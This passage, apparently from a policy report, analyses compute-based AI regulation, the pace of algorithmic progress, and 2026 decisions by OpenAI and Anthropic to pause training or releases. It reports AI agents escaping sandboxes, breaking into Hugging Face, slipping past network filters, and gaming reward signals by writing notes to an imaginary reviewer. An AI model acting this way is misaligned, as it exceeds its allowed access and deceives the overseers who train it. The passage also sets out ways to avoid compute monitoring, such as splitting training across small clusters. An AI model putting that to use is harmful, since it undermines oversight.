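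California's law counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, as well as for the original training run, toward its threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. The quarterly summaries matter because a lab can run a dangerous model for months before selling it. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties, including a basic report on each new model.

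New York's amended law copies most of this (New York State Senate, 2026) but gives developers much less time to report an incident. Large developers must also help pay for the office that oversees them, according to BillTrack50. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. The American laws may still work through publicity and the risk of lawsuits, but their fines would hardly affect a frontier lab's decision to release a model.

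### Limits that countries could check

A treaty needs stricter rules because each country will suspect the others of cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. At the prices used above, a run at the ban threshold costs about $1.9 million, and one at the monitoring threshold costs about $19,000.

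Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. The coalition would count new chips at the factory. Owners of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Inspectors with physical access would check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense given the thresholds. At 30 per cent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 24 days to perform 10^22 operations, but almost seven years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but would take years to finish a banned one.

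Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. AI chips in military data centres would be difficult to inspect, because a country might refuse to admit inspectors even if it had nothing to hide.

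### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

All these rules assume that a dangerous model needs a great deal of compute. Critics reply that better algorithms and data keep reducing the amount. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, then

cost after t years = starting cost ÷ r^t

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute requirement halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.83 each year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). At that rate, the cost of a $1 billion run would fall to $125 million in two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the halving time between six and eight months.

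More recent estimates often put the rate much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the requirement falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds rates of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year.

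| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of a $1bn run after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | $500m | $250m |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.83 times | $354m | $125m |
| Cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 6 times | $167m | $28m |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | $100m | $10m |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | $63m | $3.9m |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 times | $20m | $0.4m |
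| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | $17m | $0.3m |

At the best guess of ten, the run would cost $10 million after two years, less than a tenth of its cost at the eight-month rate. Chips also improve, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times a year, which would lower the cost to roughly $6 million.

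The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, in models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI included post-training and tracked the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, which is closer to what matters for control. But its rates, like many others, come from lines fitted to small numbers of models. Epoch AI's author concedes that a critic of one of his papers may be right that the true rate is as much as nine times slower. There is fairly good evidence for a several-fold fall each year, but any single figure is a guess.

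The table also understates what a follower has to spend. If the final training run takes 10 to 23 per cent of research compute, as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, a lab with a $10 million final run would spend $43–100 million on research compute, plus salaries. That would rule out most criminals and small research groups, but not a medium-sized company or a government.

Small projects may also gain less from better methods than large labs do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works like this, a hidden project on a small cluster would miss much of the benefit, and a cap on the largest runs would also slow the progress that makes the cap less effective.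 However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the conclusions about models at 10^23 rest on a 100,000-fold extrapolation. The paper also leaves out improvements in data, which the Epoch AI author thinks may explain much of the recent progress.

A fixed legal threshold covers fewer dangerous models over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, a capability that first needed 10^26 operations needs 10^25 after one year and 10^24 after two. Some strong models were already below the thresholds in 2025. Scher and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as near-frontier models, and estimate that they took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. Both figures are below even the EU's threshold, although the Commission could still designate such models for other reasons.

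Legislators foresaw some of this. The Commission must amend the EU threshold when technical progress requires it, and from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly whether to update the state's definitions. But California intends its definition to follow the frontier, which would tend to raise the compute threshold as training runs grow. Controlling a fixed level of danger requires lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, and Anthony Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that an international agency should be able to reduce its compute limit for this reason. California's legislature avoided burdening small companies and accepted that it might need another law if models behind the frontier became dangerous.

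### Ways around a large training run

Distillation, or training on a better model's outputs, can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance for about 3 per cent of the training compute. A developer could use distillation to approach a frontier model's performance without crossing any threshold. An early version of New York's law, published by the State Senate, closed this gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model, but the amended definition has no such clause. A lab can make distillation harder by limiting access to its model, but it still has to serve paying customers.

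Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder still to control. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the American frontier, and Chinese developers publish many of their best models. A trained model is made up of numbers called weights, which Barnett puts at around one terabyte for the leading open models. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the proposed treaty could just about hold such a model. Limits on training therefore have to stop a dangerous model before anyone publishes it, because nobody can reliably recall the copies.

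Developers might also split a training run across many small sites. Suppose a developer has 100 days and loses no efficiency by splitting the work. A run of 10^24 operations would need about 390 H100s, or 25 clusters of 16, and cost about $12 million. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 39,000 H100s, or 2,400 clusters, and cost $1.2 billion. Even under this generous assumption, a developer could break a low compute limit much more easily than it could hide a frontier project.

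Regulators could respond in some ways, but none is easy. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Meanwhile, frontier companies continue to publish research on efficient distributed training.

A model can also become more capable after training if its user lets it work longer on each problem. The legal thresholds count only training compute, so a model could fall below them and still become dangerous with enough inference. Barnett points out that very heavy inference may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. That protection weakens as inference gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

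### How much time control buys

Defenders of compute governance can accept most of these objections, because a capability that later becomes cheap may still appear first in an expensive model. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If the most dangerous capabilities appear first in these models, regulators have only a few companies to watch. Before those capabilities spread, regulators then have time to repair software, prepare defences against biological weapons or agree on stricter rules.

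The length of the delay depends on r:

years until the cost falls from A to B = ln(A ÷ B) ÷ ln(r)

The cost of a capability would fall from $1 billion to $10 million in 4.4 years if it halved every eight months, in two years if it fell tenfold a year, and in 14 months if it fell fiftyfold a year. A follower whose compute budget grew fivefold a year would have a shorter wait. If it started with a hundredth of the leader's compute and the compute needed fell tenfold a year (r = 10), it could match the leader's original model after about 14 months.

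A country that acts alone may get even less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would require an international deal. Amodei puts more weight on domestic rules. Lifland modelled one that Amodei supports, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a much more capable model to develop its successors. In the model, this rule delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The model is highly uncertain, but it suggests that a domestic rule on this scale would delay automation by months rather than years.

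Scher and colleagues want to stop the erosion by restricting research into better algorithms. Without this, a compute limit would not hold for long. The 16 chips would take almost seven years to train a model with 10^24 operations. If r were 3, they could train an equally capable model in about three months after three years of progress. If r were 10, they could do so in 24 days after two years. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them. But AI systems already do much of the research at leading labs, and interviewing people becomes less useful as AI does more of it.

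### The price of concentration

Compute governance works best when a few organisations control most of the hardware, so its supporters have reason to preserve that concentration even though it is dangerous in other ways. Barnett recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated and limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent from large cloud companies instead. This would make chips easier to track but would also strengthen those cloud companies. A few rich companies can lobby against the rules meant to restrain them, and a government that controls access to their chips can misuse that power.

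Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance could concentrate power, threaten privacy and leak commercial secrets. They recommend legal safeguards and would exempt small-scale computing. Falling costs make that exemption harder to keep, because regulators have to watch smaller and smaller clusters to control the same capability. Scher and colleagues object morally to monitoring consumer computers, which is one reason they want to restrict research instead.

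They also argue that doing nothing would concentrate power even more. If a private company built an AI far more capable than any human, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a good argument for an agreement that stops everyone from building such a system, but a much weaker one for a licensing scheme that lets a few approved companies continue while others have to stop.

High costs also exclude the people best placed to check the labs' claims. A university can rarely afford to train a frontier model in several ways to find out what makes it deceptive. Open-weight models give outsiders much more freedom to experiment, but they also give everyone else that freedom. Public computing capacity would avoid that problem. California's law set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform for researchers, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. CalCompute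 would need a very large budget to be useful for work at the frontier.

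## Whether labs accept delay when it is costly

Until governments can enforce limits on compute, labs largely decide how fast to go. If financial pressure weakens caution, labs can be expected to cut tests and loosen safeguards as their bills grow. If commercial success funds caution, a rich lab can be expected to be willing to hold a model back at a loss. A dozen or so public decisions from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to these predictions, nearly all of them by OpenAI or Anthropic. The most useful are those where caution hurt the lab's business and the lab had a real choice. Outsiders usually know about such a decision only because the lab announced it, and they have to estimate the loss themselves.

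### Shorter tests and conditional safeguards

The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with other labs, which fits the race model better than the arguments about debt. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

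The reply may be partly right, because calendar time is an imperfect measure of testing. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, government bodies and other outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the models, according to Quartz. Fifty people working full time could do 2,000 hours of testing in a week. But some faults take longer to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into the work. More time doesn't guarantee that testing will reveal serious problems, either. After its models broke into real computer systems in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

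OpenAI also rewrote its safety framework in April 2025, adding a clause that allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already had a similar provision, under which the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capability level without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

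These clauses have a reasonable justification. If a dangerous system is already on the market, a second lab that withholds a similar one gives up revenue and may protect hardly anyone. But the lab that stands to lose the revenue also judges whether its rival's safeguards are good enough, often without seeing them in full. Until a lab uses its clause, the clause is evidence only of what the lab expects to do under pressure. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which at least makes its clause possible to check.

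### Dismissed researchers and an understated risk report

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the manner of communication with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

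OpenAI had asked METR to help assess its models' behaviour after a security breach in July, so it had clearly authorised some contact. The dispute is over what the researchers shared and how they shared it, and outsiders cannot judge that without seeing the messages. Neither account describes OpenAI shortening a test or releasing a model too early to save money. The case matters more for its effect on the staff who remain. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, managers will hear fewer objections, and the public will learn of fewer cases in which the company put money ahead of safety.

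Several senior people had already left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) named the head of ethics, the head of safety systems, a former head of mission alignment and a former leader of safety teams. People leave for many reasons, so this list does not show which of them objected to a particular decision.

In August 2026 Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. It cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In November METR reviewed the report and concluded that it understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. METR also estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

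Safeguards that suit one rate of progress may be too slow for twice that rate, so the error bears on whether a pause was necessary. The error may have been honest, since acceleration is hard to measure while it is happening and METR had later data. Anthropic also invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff, which a company trying to hide the problem would have had little reason to do. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers speed up.

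### Pauses that followed an incident

Labs slowed down or held something back at least nine times in 2026:

| When | Lab | Decision | What prompted it | What it held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of a training run | Signs that the model was cheating | Training |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month | Faults that its own staff found | Changes to training |
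| July | OpenAI | Withdrew internal access to a long-running model | Attempts to get round its restrictions | Internal use |
| August | OpenAI | Stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold | A breach at another company, and strong test results for a new model | Training |
| August | Anthropic | Stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks | Unauthorised access to real systems | Training |
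| September | OpenAI | Stopped training and evaluating its newest models for 11 days | An agent that got past network limits | Training |
| September | OpenAI | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Doubts among its researchers | Release |
| November | Anthropic | Postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks | No incident, according to the company | Training |
| Disclosed in November | Anthropic | Held back general release of new frontier models | Weak filters against misuse | Release |

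OpenAI's August pause was partly a response to damage already done and partly a precaution against a more capable model. In July, its models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI found that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

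OpenAI said that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to research but gave no sum. A rough ceiling is possible. If its research compute tripled from the projected $9 billion in 2025, as its total compute spending has roughly done each year, two weeks of it would cost

$9 billion × 3 × 2/52 ≈ $1.0 billion

The pause covered only some of this research, and OpenAI could use the freed chips for other work, so the waste was probably much smaller. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A lab in that position loses less by interrupting training than one with idle data centres. The shortage would have made the pause easier to accept, though it may not have caused it.

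The pause did not keep Astra off the market for long either. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by the time of Siddiqui's article, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. Altman had said the pause would affect later models and that he still expected to release new ones soon. The extra monitoring is a more lasting cost, since OpenAI told reporters it would not pass this on to customers. But OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute the monitoring covers, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost.

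On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training exploited a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot outside its sandbox. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training its latest generation of models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It also abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more work on alignment. ChatGPT and the public service for developers kept running, so customers noticed nothing. OpenAI lifted the pause on 1 October, according to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

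By the same rough method, 11 days of all OpenAI's research compute would cost about $0.8 billion, plus whatever it had already spent on the abandoned run. This pause is stronger evidence of restraint than the one in August, because OpenAI stopped a broader range of work and discarded some of it over an incident it judged less serious than the July breach. But it had just promised to be more careful, and would have looked foolish if it had carried on as before.

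In several cases, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to real systems while outside organisations were testing it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills, briefly paused its own, and stopped training for several weeks in the riskier reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks and rewards in which a model practises). By the end of August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review.

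Anthropic published this account on 31 August and described changes from the previous month, so the pause almost certainly overlapped with the company's public argument that it did not need to slow down. The two are compatible because Anthropic had stopped part of its training, not all development of its most capable models. But an outsider relying on the company's mid-August statements would have underestimated how much it had stopped.

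Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, points out that both companies were preparing for trillion-dollar share listings at the time. Investors dislike uncontrolled security failures, and a lab whose agents have broken into another firm's systems needs to fix the problem whether or not it cares about long-term risk. More than 1,100 employees of four labs had also signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development, and managers who ignored them risked losing staff who would be very hard to replace. These pauses are good evidence that labs will interrupt training for a few weeks when the danger is obvious, but weak evidence about what labs do when a danger is uncertain and nobody is watching.

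### Steps taken before an incident

Anthropic took several precautions before its models caused any problems outside the company. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers that earned it rewards for honesty. In April the company stopped changing its training environments for roughly a month. Its checks had not kept up with the new environments, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded or punished the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thoughts. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairing them.

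A model that cheats is also a poor product, so the company might have made these repairs for commercial reasons alone. In April, Anthropic took a step that was harder to justify by short-term sales. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features until they met set criteria. Most teams had met them by early summer. Revenue kept growing fast during this period, so demand for the models more than made up for any sales lost by delaying features.

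OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice on 28 September, when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. In July the company had the same problem with a model trained to work for long periods without giving up, which treated the limits of its sandbox as another obstacle. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account of how it withdrew access, strengthened the safeguards and then let staff use the model again.

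The conference was an obvious occasion to launch GPT-6.1, so OpenAI probably lost some publicity and early sales by delaying. But it had other reasons to wait. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the same day, at a time when technology companies were under pressure to answer for misuse of their models, and OpenAI had paused its frontier training a week earlier. Customers also would not have wanted an agent that exceeded its instructions. Still, OpenAI held back a finished product because its own researchers had raised concerns, as the optimistic view predicts.

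Delaying a release is better evidence that a lab will give up revenue than delaying training is. A lab that postpones a training run can keep selling its current models and use the chips for something else, so any loss comes months later. If it instead holds back a finished model, it has already paid for that model and starts losing sales at once. But a release delay does less for safety if staff keep using the model, because a model can escape its sandbox or help build a more dangerous successor without going on sale. The incidents that led to the pauses of August and September all happened during training or tests.

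In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an export-control directive forced it to suspend both. The company called the order a misunderstanding, apologised to customers and worked to restore access. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected that this order did not follow a fair and transparent process and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Its objections may have been right. The episode illustrates how a lab that supports such powers in principle may resist when a government uses them, but it is not evidence of restraint because the suspension was forced.

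### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September, Amodei had given two reasons for slowing down in the first of two essays on pacing. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the breach at Hugging Face, where a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He insisted that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

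In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators with the same access as employees. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, and slow frontier development if safety falls behind. Amodei announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. The company had postponed starting pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the models' weights from theft and improve their alignment. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Anthropic said that no incident had caused the delay.

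Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, likewise described the pause as still in force. Neither article gave a starting date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so a pause still in force on 30 November had lasted at most three weeks, unless it exempted those two models. Without dates, nobody can work out how much revenue the company gave up.

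The cost of the training delay is easier to bound. The earlier estimate of $0.3–0.8 billion for a six-week halt assumed the chips would sit idle, but Anthropic kept its smaller-scale research going. The larger cost may come in 2027, when the new model reaches customers late. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. He expects the continuing research to make up some of the lost time, but "far from all" of it (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

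Moving staff may slow Anthropic more than the postponed run does. The company had already transferred dozens of technical employees from its core model-building teams to alignment and security, and in November it was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior leaders in capabilities. If they made up a tenth of its research labour, the formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt implies that software progress would slow by about 6 per cent:

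1 − 0.9^0.55 ≈ 0.06

The true share is unknown, and senior leaders probably matter more than their number suggests.

Mowshowitz had interpreted the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. A month or so later it did slow down alone, at least briefly. The two positions are closer than they look, because a lab can recover from a six-week delay, and Amodei still wants a law to bind everyone before labs slow much further. The prospectus also had to warn investors about anything that could hurt the company, including falling behind, while the essay was mostly an argument to lawmakers. The delay therefore disproves only the strongest version of the pessimistic view, that a lab with such large commitments can never stop.

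Amodei disclosed the delay after Anthropic's shares had started trading on 19 November, so the bad news could no longer reduce the proceeds of the listing. He did not say when he had decided on the delay. The company was also under growing pressure from critics. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A visible sacrifice could help to repair the company's reputation and win over a new Congress.

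Amodei's theory makes the motive harder to identify. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. If caution attracts talented staff in this way, it also benefits the company. A cautious decision could then be sincere and still be weak evidence of what the company would do when caution did not benefit it.

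Dario Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this only in part. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when it loses out in the near term and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside.

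### The share price as a test

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to close at $106.45 on the day it announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If investors punish caution, postponing a product should lower a company's value, so the rise looks like evidence that they do not.

Economists test such claims with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return it would probably have had without the news:

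expected return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here α is the share's usual return when the market does not move, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. A share with a β of 2 tends to rise 2 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent. Researchers estimate both from daily prices before the event, usually over several months. They then divide the abnormal return by the share's normal daily variation to see whether the movement was unusual.

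International Business Times' *Anthropic shares jump 15% after CEO calls for limits* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45 per cent that day, as technology shares continued to recover from a fall. Assuming α is zero, Anthropic's abnormal return would be 14.4, 13.0 or 11.5 per cent for a β of 1, 2 or 3 respectively. The market's rebound therefore explains only a small part of the rise, although AI companies may have gained more than the index.

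The rest of the calculation is unreliable because Anthropic had traded on only six earlier days, too few to estimate β or the share's normal daily variation. If that variation was 5 per cent, an abnormal return of 13 per cent would be 2.6 times as large and quite surprising. If it was 10 per cent, as it might be for a newly listed company whose value investors disagree about, the return would be only 1.3 times as large and fairly ordinary.

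Other news could also have moved the price. Rumours had spread over the weekend, which the company had not confirmed, that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Such a discovery would alarm the public, but it might also suggest to investors that Anthropic's technology was far ahead. Nolan reported that the shares were up about 7 per cent when the market opened, so they rose roughly another 8 per cent during the day. Investors had already had a chance to read the essay by then, so the opening price should have reflected most of its effect. The later rise probably came more from the market's recovery, the rumours or momentum.

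Even a perfect event study would be unlikely to detect the cost of a six-week delay. Suppose the delay cost Anthropic $2.8 billion in profit, equal to the total lost sales estimated earlier for one quarter. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, that would lower the share price by about 0.2 per cent. A loss ten times as large would lower it by about 2 per cent, which a volatile share can easily gain or lose in a morning. Investors could therefore have fully priced in the cost of the delay and still bid the shares up 15 per cent for other reasons.

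Even a genuine rise would not mean that investors value safety. They may have expected the announcement to reduce the risk of lawsuits or harsher regulation, or concluded that a model that needs so much protection must be very powerful. The day's trading shows at most that a short delay did not cause the share price to collapse. This is still useful for a board to know, because fear of a collapse could discourage it from delaying a model at all.

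### Whether six weeks is enough

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed Amodei's essay but considered the plan far too weak. Lifland reported that in the group's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length, although the group thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues while the large run waits, so the lab has better methods when the run starts and recovers most of the lost time.

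Amodei seems to expect a larger effect, since he says continued research will not make up most of the delay. He may mean when the next model is ready, while the AI Futures Project forecasts when AI reaches a certain level of danger. A model could arrive a month late but be better than it would have been in November. In that case, customers would wait through most of the delay, but AI would reach that level of danger only a few days later than it otherwise would have.

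A smaller promise in the same essay may have more effect than the six-week postponement, because it applies to every new model and the delays add up. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help improve the capabilities of its successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei calls this an experiment, and he wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that if labs followed the 14-day rule throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A 60- to 90-day rule would delay the automation of office work by three and a half to five months.

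The AI Futures Project also disagrees with Amodei about what should trigger a slowdown. Amodei would block models that cross a capability threshold unless safety and security have improved to match, but he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that labs can use for AI research, and would rather pause that research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. By the group's standards, Anthropic could therefore accept a real commercial loss and still not slow down enough to make much difference.

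### Evidence that would settle the question

Labs could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they test. The Financial Times had to rely on unnamed sources for a comparison of testing times that OpenAI could have published itself. For each new model, labs could give the dates when training ended, outside testers got access and the model was released, along with the number of tester-hours and any planned tests they skipped. If a lab's testing time shrank while its models became more capable, it would have to explain whether automation had made up for the lost weeks.

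A record of decisions about delays that would reduce revenue would be even more revealing. Each entry could state what staff recommended, how long the delay was, how much money managers expected to lose and who made the final choice. The record would need to include delays that managers refused, since a list of pauses alone would make any lab look cautious. Labs have good reasons not to publish some of this immediately, but evaluators who work inside a company could check the record and report totals. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than slowdowns that each company improvises.

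All the pauses described here come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they do not show whether Google DeepMind, which has a wealthy parent company, is more willing to delay.

Anthropic will face an early test in January if it finds that its security or alignment work is not ready and has to decide whether to wait again. It will face a harder test after October 2027, when its scheduled payments rise steeply. If it still holds models back after that date, in a quarter when sales disappoint, that will be much stronger evidence against the pessimists' view than any delay in 2026, when it had over $100 billion in cash.

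## What other industries show about financial strain and safety

Frontier labs are too new and too few for anyone to compare their safety in lean and prosperous years. But economists have matched decades of accident records from airlines, factories and nuclear plants with the owners' finances. The results differ partly because companies can face two kinds of pressure. A company that is short of cash has trouble paying for everything it needs. A company under growth pressure may have plenty of cash, but investors will punish it if its sales or profits fall short of what they expect.

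### Companies that are short of cash

Airlines are a good place to start because a crash is very hard to conceal. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accidents of 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins, meaning profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Because an accident can itself reduce profits, Rose used the margin from the year before:

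expected accidents = departures × e^(a + b × last year's margin + other factors)

The other factors included flight length, the airline's experience and the year. The estimate of b was about −0.97. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a common measure of spread) therefore had about 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

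The relationship between profit and safety became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. This suggests that the pattern isn't just the result of good managers running airlines that are both profitable and safe. The main weakness is that accidents are rare. The average airline had 1.3 a year, and the 95 per cent margin of error around the main estimate just includes zero.

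The effect seemed to come mostly from the smaller airlines in the sample. Among the largest, profit had no clear effect on accidents. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may have watched them more closely and left them less freedom to cut corners.

Workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes, so researchers have more data on them. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury surveys with the accounts of 2,251 US firms from 2002 to 2009. They compared each workplace with itself over time. When a firm's debt rose by 22 per cent of its assets, or one standard deviation, its injury rate was 5.6 per cent higher the following year. Future debt did not predict current injuries, so injuries probably weren't driving firms into debt. However,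 cash holdings and cash flow had no clear relationship with injuries in the same comparison.

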